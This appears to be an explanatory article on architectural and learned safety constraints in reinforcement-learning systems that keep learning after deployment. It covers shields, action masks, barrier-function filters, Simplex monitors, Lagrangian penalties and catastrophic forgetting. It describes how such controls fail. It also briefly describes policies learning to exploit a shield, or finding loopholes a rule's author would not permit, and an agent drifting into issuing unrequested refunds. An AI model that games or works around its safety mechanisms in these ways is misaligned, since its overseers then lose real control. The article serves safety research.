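# Architectural and learned safety constraints in AI systems that keep learning after deployment

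## What are architectural and learned constraints, and what does continued learning change?

An architectural constraint is a mechanism outside the learned part of an AI system that blocks unsafe actions, much as a speed governor limits a lorry however hard the driver presses the pedal. A learned constraint is a tendency to avoid such actions that the system acquires through training. Many systems use both. The difference matters most when a system keeps learning after release, because further learning changes the learned part but not the outside mechanism.

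Suppose two teams each build an office delivery robot that must not enter the stairwell. The first team writes a rule into the control software, which checks each move's target position against a floor plan and cancels any move through the stairwell door. The second team trains its robot in simulation, subtracting points whenever it goes near the stairs, until it reliably takes another route. On the first day in the building, the two robots behave alike. Both then keep learning from each day's deliveries, earning points only for speed. Six months later, the first robot still cannot pass the door, though it may try to more often. The second robot's behavior there depends on how the updates, which were not chosen with stairs in mind, have changed the numbers that encode its caution.

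### Policy, reward and cost

A system's *policy* is the learned part that maps its observations to its actions. It is usually a neural network, and its parameters (or weights) are the numbers that training adjusts. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error. Each action a in a state s earns a *reward* r(s, a), and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected total, E[Σ γⁱ r(sᵢ, aᵢ)], where the discount factor γ, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less.

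A *cost* is a number, separate from reward, that counts safety violations. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated running robot that earns more reward the faster it runs and incurs a cost of 1 at every step above about 3.2 metres per second. Training must keep the expected total cost, discounted in the same way as reward, below a limit d. This is a soft constraint because it limits an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still sometimes break the speed limit. A hard constraint allows no violations.

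*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) sorts safe reinforcement learning methods into three groups: those that reshape the reward, those that add a cost function, and those that block unsafe actions at runtime. The first two groups produce a *learned constraint*, which is safe behaviour that training stores in the policy's parameters. A chatbot's habit of refusing harmful requests is also a learned constraint. Blocking at runtime is an *architectural constraint*, a safety mechanism outside the policy that the policy's own training does not change.

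### A scale, and a test

Real systems fall along a scale between the two. The stairwell robot could have any of these:

| Constraint | What it consists of | Can the policy's training signal change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | A list of forbidden positions in the code | No, an engineer has to edit it |
| Shield | A set of allowed moves, computed from a model of the building and a safety rule | No, unless the robot's own experience also rewrites the model |
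| Trained filter | A second network that scores each proposed move for danger | Not while its weights stay frozen, but yes if the same feedback trains both networks |
| Trained disposition | The policy's own parameters | Yes, at every update |

A shield does more than a list because a move can be harmless in itself and still leave no safe way out, as when the robot speeds up on a polished floor that slopes towards the stairs. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. It describes safety filters as components that detect such moves in advance and modify them, whichever policy proposed them. It also proposes applying the idea to conversation, and gives a hypothetical example in which the filter changes an assistant's advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. Conversations have no equivalent of a floor plan, so such a filter would have to be largely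 a learned model itself.

A constraint's form is therefore a poor guide to whether it is architectural or learned. The test in the last column, whether the signal that trains the policy can change the constraint, is more useful. By that test, a neural network is an architectural constraint if its weights stay frozen while the policy learns, but a rule in plain English is not if it is in a notes file that the agent may revise as it gains experience. Guardrails that learn are harder to classify. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) describes a guardrail whose own tools evolve. Classifying a guardrail that learns depends on which feedback drives its learning and whether the guarded agent can influence that feedback.

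*Update constraints*, which limit how learning may change the parameters but do not restrict actions, fit awkwardly on the scale. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a mild form that penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, propose a strict form, in which every update must end inside a region of parameter values that they have certified as safe for the original task.

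### Four ways to keep learning

A system can change its behaviour without learning. A robot that sees a trolley in the corridor and steers round it has updated its estimate of the situation but not its parameters. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of adjustment from training. It also distinguishes memory from training, since a system can retain records or skills for later use without changing its weights. Deployed systems continue to learn in four main ways.

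The most direct way to keep a deployed system learning is to update its weights from live data. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe Cursor Tab, a tool that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers train it on users' reactions to its suggestions, with 1.5 to 2 hours between releasing a version and collecting the data for the next. The ride company Lyft has matched drivers to passengers since 2021 with a system that learns from the outcomes of its own matches. Abel and Precup (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, formally define continual reinforcement learning as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning.

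Periodic retraining is more common. Behdin and colleagues use the term "train-then-fix" for keeping the policy frozen until its performance falls below some threshold, then training it again. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that practitioners in industry tend to retrain the entire network from scratch on all the data, despite the expense. This suits learned constraints fairly well, because engineers can include the safety training again each time and test the new weights before release. A two-hour cycle leaves much less time for this.

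In the third form, the task stays the same but the inputs change from one domain to the next. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studies a case at Bosch in which the models had to learn 25 product configurations over five years. Older configurations stayed in production, so a model was no use if learning the newest one made it worse at the others, and keeping all the old sensor data was often infeasible. Something similar happens to language models when developers fine-tune them (train them further after their initial training) on one field after another. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) notes that performance on the earlier tasks can drop sharply.

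The last form can happen without changing the model's weights. An agent built on a language model can store records of past work, write tools for itself and reuse both. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent as four parts that can each change: the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow. After each task, an update function takes the current parts, the record of what happened and the feedback, and returns new parts. In the paper's example, a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with good ratings starts to offer refunds that nobody asked for. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) divides the agent in nearly the same way, into model, context, tools and architecture.

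Behdin and colleagues address the objection that it would be simpler to test a system thoroughly and then freeze it. They accept that some systems need no further learning, such as a checkers program that has provably solved the game. Elsewhere, they argue, the world changes until a frozen policy no longer fits it, and the policy then either degrades unsafely or needs people to step in. In their small demonstration, friction builds up in the joint of a simulated pendulum, and the frozen policy eventually fails while the learning one adapts. The argument is fair for performance but weaker for safety. They cite a 28% higher acceptance rate for Cursor's suggestions and over $30 million a year in extra revenue for Lyft, but neither figure measures whether a safety constraint survived the updates.

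### Catastrophic forgetting

The main reason to doubt that a learned constraint will survive continued learning is *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier abilities rapidly and drastically when they learn something new. Training on a new task changes the parameters to reduce the error on that task. The old task depends on the same parameters, but training no longer takes its error into account, so nothing keeps the parameters near the values the old task needs.

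According to Van de Ven and colleagues, Hinton and co-workers conjectured in 1986 that the many small changes might mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. But McCloskey and Cohen showed in 1989, and Ratcliff confirmed a year later, that even a little training on new data erased much of what a network had learned before. The same network can learn both tasks if training interleaves examples of the two, so the forgetting comes from training on them in sequence, not from a lack of capacity.

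Protecting a network from forgetting also limits its ability to learn. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, describe a continuum between plasticity, the capacity to take in new things, and stability. A network with too much plasticity keeps losing what it has learned. One with too much stability suffers from entrenchment, in which early learning becomes so fixed in the weights that later training has little effect. In their simulations, forgetting was much weaker once the weights had become entrenched. A designer could use entrenchment to make the robot's avoidance of stairs permanent, but the robot might then be unable to learn its way around the new wing of the building.

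Large pretrained models have changed this picture somewhat. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports tests of two robot policies, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, that were pretrained on large amounts of data and then learned ten simulated tasks in sequence. With plain sequential training on object-handling tasks, the success rate on earlier tasks still fell by about 70 percentage points for one model and 75 for the other. When the researchers mixed a stored sample of the old data into each round of training, the average loss was under one point. A few steps of fine-tuning also restored skills that had seemed lost, so the models had kept some of the relevant knowledge even when they no longer performed the tasks well. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), however,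 reports severe forgetting under plain sequential fine-tuning on real-world demonstrations and argues that earlier tests overstated how robust these models are.

These experiments measured skills. Safety constraints are probably at greater risk, because their loss is harder to notice. If a robot forgets how to open a drawer, the failure is obvious the next time someone asks it to, but if it forgets to avoid the stairs, nobody can tell until it is next to them. If it has avoided the stairs well for months, its recent data also contain few examples that reinforce the constraint, and replaying old data helps only if someone kept the dangerous cases.

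Agents that learn through memory still face the dilemma, but in what *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls an externalised form. They adapt mostly through stored reflections, past experience and libraries of skills, with few or no changes to the weights.

### Three causes of failure

When a constraint stops working in a system that keeps learning, there are three possible causes, and they call for different remedies.

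Learning may have *overwritten* the constraint. The second robot faces this risk because its caution sits in the same parameters that the speed reward keeps adjusting. Penalizing changes to those parameters may not be enough, since Anisimov and colleagues point out that under EWC a sufficiently strong reward signal can override the penalty. Learning cannot overwrite a fixed rule or a shield that passes the test above. In an agent with memory, stored experience can outweigh the safety training even when that training remains intact in the weights, and the result is much the same for the person affected.

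The *world may change* while a constraint stays the same. If builders move the stairwell door, the floor plan in the first robot's software becomes wrong, and the rule keeps the robot away from a blank wall instead of the door. Koenighofer and colleagues acknowledge that a shield gives no protection against a state that its model wrongly marks as harmless, and that it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Learned constraints fail this way too, for instance if new carpet makes the stairs look unlike anything in training. Behdin and colleagues list four sources of change after deployment: conditions drift, situations arise that training never covered, people revise the goals (including safety rules), and the agent's own actions alter its surroundings.

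The *learner may also adapt to the constraint*. The first robot's rule is intact and the door has not moved, but the robot has been learning for months under a rule that cancels bad moves without penalty. It may learn to drive at the door and let the software stop it, or find a path that the rule permits but its author would not have permitted. Anisimov and colleagues warn that shields may mask the forgetting of safe behaviour without preventing it. In that case, the system as a whole stays safe while the policy inside it becomes unsafe to run without the shield.

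Overwriting is a reason to stop the constraint from changing, while a changing world is a reason to keep revising it, and it can be hard to tell which of the two is causing violations. Coursey and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to close a tap and then to push a button, in both cases without tipping a coffee mug. For one of the algorithms, violations jumped when the task changed, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. The new task could have caused that jump. But violations jumped again when the arm later returned to the button, which it had already practised, and this suggests forgetting.

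## How do shields, action masks and safety filters hold while the policy changes?

Shields, action masks and safety filters check the action a policy proposes, or the actions available to it, against a permitted set that engineers derived from a rule and a model of the environment. These checks do not use the policy's internals, and retraining the policy does not change the permitted set. The mechanisms differ in how they determine which actions are permitted and in how they handle a proposed action that is not.

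### Shields

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a shield from a safety rule and a coarse model of the environment. Their running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. A controller opens and closes the inlet valve and learns to use as little energy as possible. It must never let the tank overflow or run dry, and after each switch it must wait three seconds before switching the valve again, to limit wear.

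They write the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of moments. G means "at every moment from now on" and X means "at the next moment". With one moment per second, the tank's rule is:

```
G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X closed) → XX closed ∧ XXX closed)
∧ G((closed ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)
```

The second line requires a valve that is open now and closed a second later to stay closed for two more seconds. The third line is the same rule for opening. Both are safety rules in the technical sense, because any violation shows up within a finite time. "The tank must eventually be full" is not a safety rule, because an observer could never declare it broken. A program can translate a safety rule into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks what the rule depends on (such as how long ago the valve switched) and enters an error state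 when the rule is broken.

The model of the tank covers only the flow of water, which enters at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open and leaves at 0 to 1. It leaves out energy use, which the learner has to discover. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that dropping features irrelevant to safety can make a model much smaller, and that current methods can handle billions of states. The model must include all behaviour that can occur in reality, though it may also include behaviour that never does.

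The algorithm then combines the rule and the model into a game. The controller picks an action, the environment responds with any outcome the model allows, and the controller loses if the automaton reaches its error state. For the tank, this game has 602 states. The algorithm works backwards from the error states, collecting them into a set. It adds every state in which each action has at least one possible outcome in the set, and repeats this until no more states can be added. The remaining states form the *winning region*, from which the controller can always keep the rule. The shield permits an action only if every possible outcome lies in that region.

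For the tank, this produces a shield that forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. A level of 94 breaks no rule, but once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds at up to 2 litres per second, so the tank could reach 100 if nobody drew water. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve until the tank holds 4 litres, because up to 3 litres can drain while a closed valve has to stay closed. Both thresholds come from the backward computation and don't appear in the rule.

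Engineers can place the shield before or after the policy's choice. A shield placed before it gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield placed after it replaces unsafe choices, using the first safe action if the policy supplies a ranked list. Correcting afterwards is easier to add to an existing system because the policy needs no information about the shield. But the learning algorithm must then assign the rejected action either a penalty or the reward that the replacement earned. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must stay on after training in both cases, because a penalty does not guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions, and the replacement's reward does not discourage them.

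The shielding experiments used grid worlds, a simulated car, the tank and the Atari game *Seaquest*. Computing the shields for the grid worlds, the car and the tank took two seconds or less. The unshielded car was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster.

### Action masks

Where a policy chooses from a finite list of actions, a mask is the simplest way to enforce a shield's verdict. The policy's network gives each action a probability. The mask sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to one again. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the masked policy as

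π_m(a|s) = φ(s, a) · π(a|s) / Σ π(a′|s),

where φ(s, a) is 1 if a check has verified action a as safe in state s and 0 if not, and the sum runs over the verified actions a′.

Suppose the office robot stands at the stairwell door, and its policy gives a probability of 0.60 to driving forward, 0.20 to turning left, 0.15 to turning right and 0.05 to waiting. Masking "forward" sets its probability to zero and rescales the other three to 0.50, 0.375 and 0.125. If months of training for speed then raise the policy's probability for "forward" to 0.99, the mask still sets it to zero. A policy that learns a value for each action, as in Q-learning, needs a slightly different mask. The algorithm picks the highest-valued permitted action, and it also considers only permitted actions when it estimates the next state's value.

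A mask accounts for later consequences only as far as its check, φ, does. If φ comes from a shield, the mask also rules out moves that lead to trouble later, which it does not do if φ is a hand-written list of forbidden positions.

Masks are harder to apply to continuous actions, such as a motor's torque. Krasowski and colleagues propose squeezing the policy's whole output range into the permitted range, but their method requires both ranges to be box-shaped and share a centre.

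### Safety filters

For continuous actions, engineers more often use a filter that changes the proposal by the smallest sufficient amount. The usual tool is a control barrier function h(s), which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

Here α is a positive constant, though the general theory also allows other increasing functions of h. The inequality lets h fall quickly far from the boundary but prevents it from falling at the boundary. The system's equations of motion link dh/dt to the action, so the inequality limits the action. The filter then outputs the permitted action closest to the proposed one. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) presents this as the minimum change to an existing controller that guarantees safety. For the systems in the paper, finding this action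 is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

If a robot is driving straight at a wall 0.5 m away, h can be its distance d to the wall. At speed v the distance shrinks at rate v, so dh/dt = −v. With α = 2 per second, the condition is −v ≥ −2d, or v ≤ 2d, so the speed limit at this distance is 1.0 m/s. The policy proposes 1.6 m/s. The filter minimises (v − 1.6)² subject to v ≤ 1.0 and outputs 1.0 m/s. A proposal of 0.7 m/s would pass unchanged. If a bad update made the policy propose 5 m/s, the output would still be 1.0 m/s.

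The speed limit falls as the robot approaches the wall, from 0.8 m/s at 0.4 m to 0.2 m/s at 0.1 m. If the policy always drives toward the wall at the maximum allowed speed, the distance in metres after t seconds is 0.5 · e^(−2t). The robot is about 7 cm from the wall after one second and never reaches it.

This calculation assumes that the filter runs often and that the robot can slow down as fast as the limit falls. A robot that held 1.0 m/s for half a second between checks would reach the wall. To keep up with the falling limit at 0.5 m, it must brake at 2 m/s². With weaker brakes, h would have to depend on speed as well as distance. Finding a valid h is often the hard part, and Krasowski and colleagues note that moving obstacles make it harder.

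The safety proofs require very few assumptions about the policy. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) proves that any sufficiently smooth controller keeps the system in the safe set if it always chooses from the permitted actions. *Characterizing Safety* (2019) describes it as common practice to start with an unverified controller and correct it with the filter.

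A *predictive safety filter* plans ahead instead of using a barrier function. At every step it looks for a short sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the policy's proposal, keeps every predicted state within the limits, and ends in a set of states where a known backup controller can hold the system indefinitely. It executes the first action and plans again. If it finds no valid plan at the next step, it continues with the previous one, which already leads to the backup set. For the robot, the backup set could be "standing still short of the wall". With brakes of 2 m/s², a robot 0.5 m from the wall can stop from about 1.4 m/s, so this filter would reduce the proposal of 1.6 m/s to slightly under 1.4, a smaller cut than the barrier condition makes. But it must solve an optimisation problem at every step, and Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to keep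 its guarantee when obstacles move, because the backup set then changes over time.

### Simplex and runtime assurance

Control engineers have an older version of this idea, called the Simplex architecture or, more broadly, runtime assurance. It pairs a complex controller that performs well but can't be fully verified with a simple, verified one. A monitor switches to the simple controller while that controller can still bring the system to safety. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes shielding as a counterpart to this design.

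Suppose the robot's simple controller only brakes, at 2 m/s², and the monitor checks ten times a second. At 1.6 m/s the robot needs 0.64 m to stop and covers another 0.16 m before the next check, so the monitor must step in while at least 0.80 m remains. A barrier filter would reduce the speed and leave the policy in control, whereas the Simplex monitor discards the policy's proposals until it is safe to hand control back. The Simplex approach is cruder, but engineers need to verify only the simple controller and the region from which it can recover, even if the policy changes with each night's training.

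Krasowski and colleagues found several learning systems built this way. In one, by Fisac and co-workers, the policy acts freely inside the safe region, and at its edge a second controller takes over and steers the system back. The calculation of that region allows for the worst disturbance within given bounds, but the computation required grows so steeply with the number of state dimensions that it becomes infeasible for systems with more than four.

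### Why the policy's parameters drop out of the proof

The guarantee behind all these mechanisms comes from a proof by induction, which Krasowski and colleagues set out in general terms. A state is *covered* if the check has verified at least one action there. The check verifies an action only if every state the action could lead to is both safe and covered.

If the system starts in a covered state, the mechanism has at least one verified action available. It executes one, either the policy's choice or a substitute. Every state that action can lead to is safe and covered, so the same reasoning applies at the next step and at every step after it.

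The policy's parameters affect only which verified action the system takes, and the proof covers all of those actions. The proof therefore holds whether the parameters stay fixed, change after every step, or are reset to random numbers. Catastrophic forgetting may lead the policy to propose forbidden moves often, and the robot may become slow or useless, but it never carries out those moves. Testing a learned constraint cannot provide the same guarantee, because a test covers only the parameters the policy had when it was tested.

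The proof depends on five conditions.

1. The model covers reality. It must include everything relevant to safety that the real system can do, with allowance for disturbances. If water flowed into Alshiekh and colleagues' tank at 3 litres per second, which their model rules out, the game would count this as a win for the controller, and from then on the shield would guarantee nothing. For barrier functions, *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system still stays within a relaxed version of the safe set. That is little help at a wall unless the designers have left a margin.

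2. The rule covers the harm. The *Seaquest* shield makes the submarine surface before its oxygen runs out and stops it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. It has no rule about collisions, so the learner could keep both rules perfectly and still hit something. Designers also narrow rules on purpose. Krasowski and colleagues report that they often settle for "legal safety", which leaves out unavoidable accidents that others cause.

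3. The mechanism observes the state correctly, within known error bounds. Suppose the robot's sensor always reads 0.1 m too far. When the robot touches the wall, the filter still calculates with a distance of 0.1 m and allows 0.2 m/s. If the designers know the size of the error, they can subtract it from every reading. Alshiekh and colleagues avoided the problem in *Seaquest* by reading the shield's inputs directly from the simulator, while the policy saw only the screen.

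4. A safe action always exists. If someone switches the filter on when the robot is 0.2 m from the wall and moving at 1.6 m/s, no command can prevent the collision. Koenighofer and colleagues note that nobody can compute a shield for a situation without a safe action, and that the practical answer is to lower the safety requirement. The failure can also be numerical. In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, small rounding errors sometimes left the search for the closest safe action without a solution, and the system needed a fallback.

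5. The learner cannot alter the mechanism. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield in advance, and nothing in the learning loop writes to it.

Continued learning breaks the fifth condition if it also updates the model or the rule. Even if both stay fixed, learning can expose existing gaps in them, because the changed policy takes the system into states that the old policy never visited. A faulty shield may work for months only because the original policy never reached the states where the shield fails.

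### Shields that accept some risk

A rule that allows no risk can block almost everything an agent tries to do. In a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, Heck and colleagues tested an agent that pursued reward without regard for safety. An absolute shield allowed only 2% of its actions.

Probabilistic shields can allow actions that carry some risk. In Koenighofer and colleagues' version, the designer chooses a threshold ε and a horizon of h steps. For each action, the shield computes the probability of reaching a bad state within h steps if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, and it allows the action if that probability is at most ε. In their demonstration, a simulated drone delivers a package among buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that wind pushes it off course. With ε = 0, the drone learned a long route round a building. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, it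 flew between the buildings, keeping slightly further from the walls than an unshielded drone. It also learned faster and earned more reward at these thresholds than with no shield or with the zero-risk shield. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations.

The shield's weakness is that it calculates risk as if the agent will act as safely as possible after the current action, which a learned policy may not do. Suppose a shortcut carries an 8% risk of a crash and the threshold is 10%. The shield allows the shortcut every time, and an agent that takes it four times in a row has a 28% chance of crashing. Koenighofer and colleagues acknowledge this and accept it in order to keep the shield permissive.

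When a shield allows some risk, the total risk depends on how often the policy uses that allowance, which can change as learning updates the policy's parameters. A policy that rarely took a permitted shortcut at release may take it on every trip after months of training for speed, even though the shield still works as designed.

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield design can remove the difficulty entirely. For any threshold strictly between zero and one, there are environments in which no shield can both keep every policy within the threshold and leave every safe policy alone. Their example needs only five states. The agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, each room offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the threshold is 0.5. A policy is acceptable if it takes the fatal action in just one room, but not if it does so in both. When the agent proposes the fatal action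 in one room, the shield cannot observe what it would have done in the other. If the shield blocks the action, it may interfere with an acceptable policy, and if it allows the fatal action in both rooms, it lets through a policy that always fails.

Heck and colleagues also tested a power-management task in which a device must serve requests before its battery runs out. The unshielded agent reached a bad state with probability 0.479. A common type of probabilistic shield did not change that probability at thresholds of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.2.

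They propose starting with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then adding permissions one at a time from a record of what the agent has proposed. Before each addition, the algorithm calculates the highest risk that any policy could run under the enlarged shield, and it rejects the addition if that risk exceeds the threshold. This restores the guarantee for every policy. On the power task, this shield kept the risk at 0.010, 0.050 and 0.097 for the three thresholds and allowed 79%, 85% and 91% of the agent's actions.

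Another version adds permissions while the agent is running. It meets the fifth condition even though the permissions come from the agent's own proposals, because a fixed calculation determines which ones are added. Heck and colleagues prove that adding permissions between episodes is safe, but adding them at every step can allow an unsafe policy. The method requires a complete model of the environment, including its probabilities. The threshold applies to a single episode, so risk accumulates across episodes. If a robot has a 1% risk of failure each day and the days are independent, it has a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 days.

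### Replacing, projecting and masking compared

Krasowski and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of ways to correct an action. They sorted 47 published methods into those that replace an unsafe action with a safe one, those that project it onto the closest safe one (as a barrier filter does), and those that mask unsafe actions. They tested all three approaches on two simulated balancing tasks, an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, using the same precomputed set of safe states for each approach. They trained each approach on each task with five learning set-ups and ten random seeds, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

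None of the protected systems violated the safety rule during or after training. A policy changes fastest during training, so this is a fair test of whether the mechanisms depend on the policy. The table gives average results for trained quadrotor policies under three of the learning set-ups. Rewards closer to zero are better, and "replacement" here means choosing a safe action at random.

| Learning set-up | Unprotected: reward (violation rate) | Replacement: reward | Projection: reward | Masking: reward |
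|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.90 (0.95) | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 (0.94) | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 (0.00) | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |

Two of these unprotected policies failed almost completely, while the third learned to stay safe and earned slightly more than any of its protected counterparts. Protection can therefore reduce performance somewhat when the policy would have been safe anyway. Replacement did best on average over the five set-ups, but not in every one, as the table shows. Projection puts the system right at the edge of the permitted set, which often leaves few safe actions for the next step.

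A small penalty each time the mechanism intervened improved the results further. With discrete PPO and a backup controller supplying the replacement actions, the share of steps that needed correction fell from 41% to 1%.

These results support the proof's conclusion but do not test whether its conditions hold. The simulator provided the correct state, and the disturbances stayed within the range covered by the safety calculation. The tasks were also small. Krasowski and colleagues found little work on complex, high-dimensional systems and few applications outside simulation. Outside simulation, an engineer has to establish that each condition holds instead of assuming it.

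## Why does further training erode safe behaviour in reinforcement learning?

A learned constraint, unlike a shield, exists only in the policy's parameters, so any change to them can weaken it. How easily it weakens depends partly on how the policy learned it.

### How training makes a policy safe

Engineers usually state the task as a *constrained Markov decision process*, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a cost and a limit added. Write J_R(π) for the expected discounted total of reward under a policy π, and J_C(π) for the same total of cost. The problem is then to

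maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

The simplest approach is to subtract the cost from the reward and train on the result, r(s, a) − β · c(s, a), with any standard algorithm, where the designer has to choose the weight β. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) calculates that a penalty applied once to every episode containing a violation must exceed the gap between the highest reward available with a violation and the highest available without one.

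Suppose the office robot earns 14 points for a delivery through a forbidden corridor and 10 for one by the best permitted route. A penalty of 5 for using the corridor makes the permitted route the better choice. If the operator later raises the bonus for speed, so that the two routes earn 20 and 12 points, the gap grows from 4 to 8, which is more than the penalty. Further training will then teach the robot to use the corridor, even though the penalty still applies.

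Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty automatically. They replace the constrained problem with

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d),

where λ is the *multiplier*, the current price of a unit of cost. The policy trains on r − λc, and after each round the algorithm updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_C(π) − d))

With a limit of 25 and a step size η of 0.02, an average cost of 40 raises λ by 0.3 and an average cost of 15 lowers it by 0.2. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that, given unlimited data, this approach converges to the best permitted policy.

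That guarantee holds only for a problem that stays the same, and only at the end of training. Before then, λ can be too low for the current policy. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) gives this as the reason Lagrangian methods often violate constraints during training. A change of task can bring this problem back. If a running robot loses a leg and can no longer reach the speed limit, its cost stays below d and λ drifts towards zero. When someone repairs the leg, training resumes with almost no penalty on speed.

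*Constrained policy optimization* (CPO) restricts each update instead. Among policies close to the current one, it chooses the one with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost stays within the limit. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared CPO with a multiplier method in simulated robot navigation. The multiplier method had significant violations during training, whether λ started at 0 or 4, while CPO stayed safe. But CPO predicts cost from data on the current task, so it does not check whether an update is safe in conditions the system encountered earlier.

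### Why new training undoes it

The parameters that make a policy slow down near stairs also control its behaviour everywhere else. Each training step changes the parameters θ by a small amount Δθ, chosen to raise the reward on the new data. This changes the expected cost J_C by approximately ∇J_C · Δθ, where the gradient ∇J_C points in the direction in which cost rises fastest. If the new training signal does not include the cost, nothing prevents the expected cost from rising.

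When the reward conflicts with the safety constraint, further training without the penalty erodes safe behaviour more than random drift would. A policy that maximises reward within the limit normally sits at the limit, where the push towards more reward exactly balances the penalty, so ∇J_R = λ∇J_C. Here J_C is the quantity the constraint limits. If training then continues on the same reward without the penalty, the first step follows ∇J_R, which is also the direction in which J_C rises fastest. Training on a different task may move the parameters in another direction and by chance leave the constraint intact or even strengthen it.

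An agent can lose safe behaviour even when the penalty for danger stays in place, because a policy that avoids danger stops producing data about it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, built a simple game to demonstrate this. A player on a hill earns more reward the higher it climbs, but falls off if it goes too far. The agent was a deep Q-network, which learns a value for each action from a store of recent experience. It quickly learned to turn back before the edge. As training continued, falls made up a shrinking share of its data, and it eventually began always moving uphill, even though falling still ended the episode.

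One remedy was to add a second network, trained to predict whether a fall was near, with its own permanent store of dangerous states. Its prediction lowered the value the agent assigned to moving towards the edge. In the hill game, every agent trained this way stopped falling within 14 episodes. Replaying the dangerous states more often to the original network did not help. The remedy was less successful in the Atari game *Seaquest*, where agents earned more reward but lost lives at about the same rate. The experiments used small problems and an old algorithm, but the mechanism that erodes safe behaviour applies to any learner that trains mostly on its own recent behaviour.

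### Elastic weight consolidation

EWC tries to keep the important parameters near their old values. After training on task A, it stores the parameters θ*_A and estimates how much each one mattered. While the network learns task B, it minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (k/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

Here L_B is the loss on the new task, k sets the strength of the penalty, and Fᵢ is the *Fisher information* of parameter i. To estimate Fᵢ, the algorithm samples actions from the old task and averages the squared gradient of their log-probability with respect to that parameter. A parameter that strongly affects the old policy's choices gets a high Fᵢ, so changing it incurs a larger penalty.

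A policy with a single parameter shows what the penalty can and cannot do. Let the safety loss be ½(θ − 1)², so that safety training ends at θ = 1, and let the new task's loss be ½(θ + 1)², which is lowest at θ = −1. With F = 1, EWC minimises

½(θ + 1)² + (k/2)(θ − 1)².

Setting the derivative (θ + 1) + k(θ − 1) to zero gives θ = (k − 1)/(k + 1).

| Penalty weight k | Final θ | Safety loss | New task's loss |
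|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| 99 | 0.98 | 0.0002 | 1.96 |

No finite k keeps θ at 1. That may be acceptable if some values below 1 are also safe. For example, if every θ above 0.8 is safe, any k greater than 9 is enough. But the k required depends on the scale of the new task's loss. If that loss is ten times larger, the optimum becomes (k − 10)/(k + 10), and k must exceed 90. A designer who sets k before knowing the later tasks cannot be sure that it is large enough.

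EWC may also fail to protect behaviour that avoids a rare danger, because it averages F over the old policy's steps and so mainly protects what that policy did often. Suppose θ affects the robot's choices only next to the stairs, and a well-behaved robot spends one step in a thousand there. The other 999 steps contribute zeros to the average, so F is about a thousandth of what it would be if every sample came from beside the stairs. With k = 4, the effective penalty weight is 0.004, and θ ends up at −0.99.

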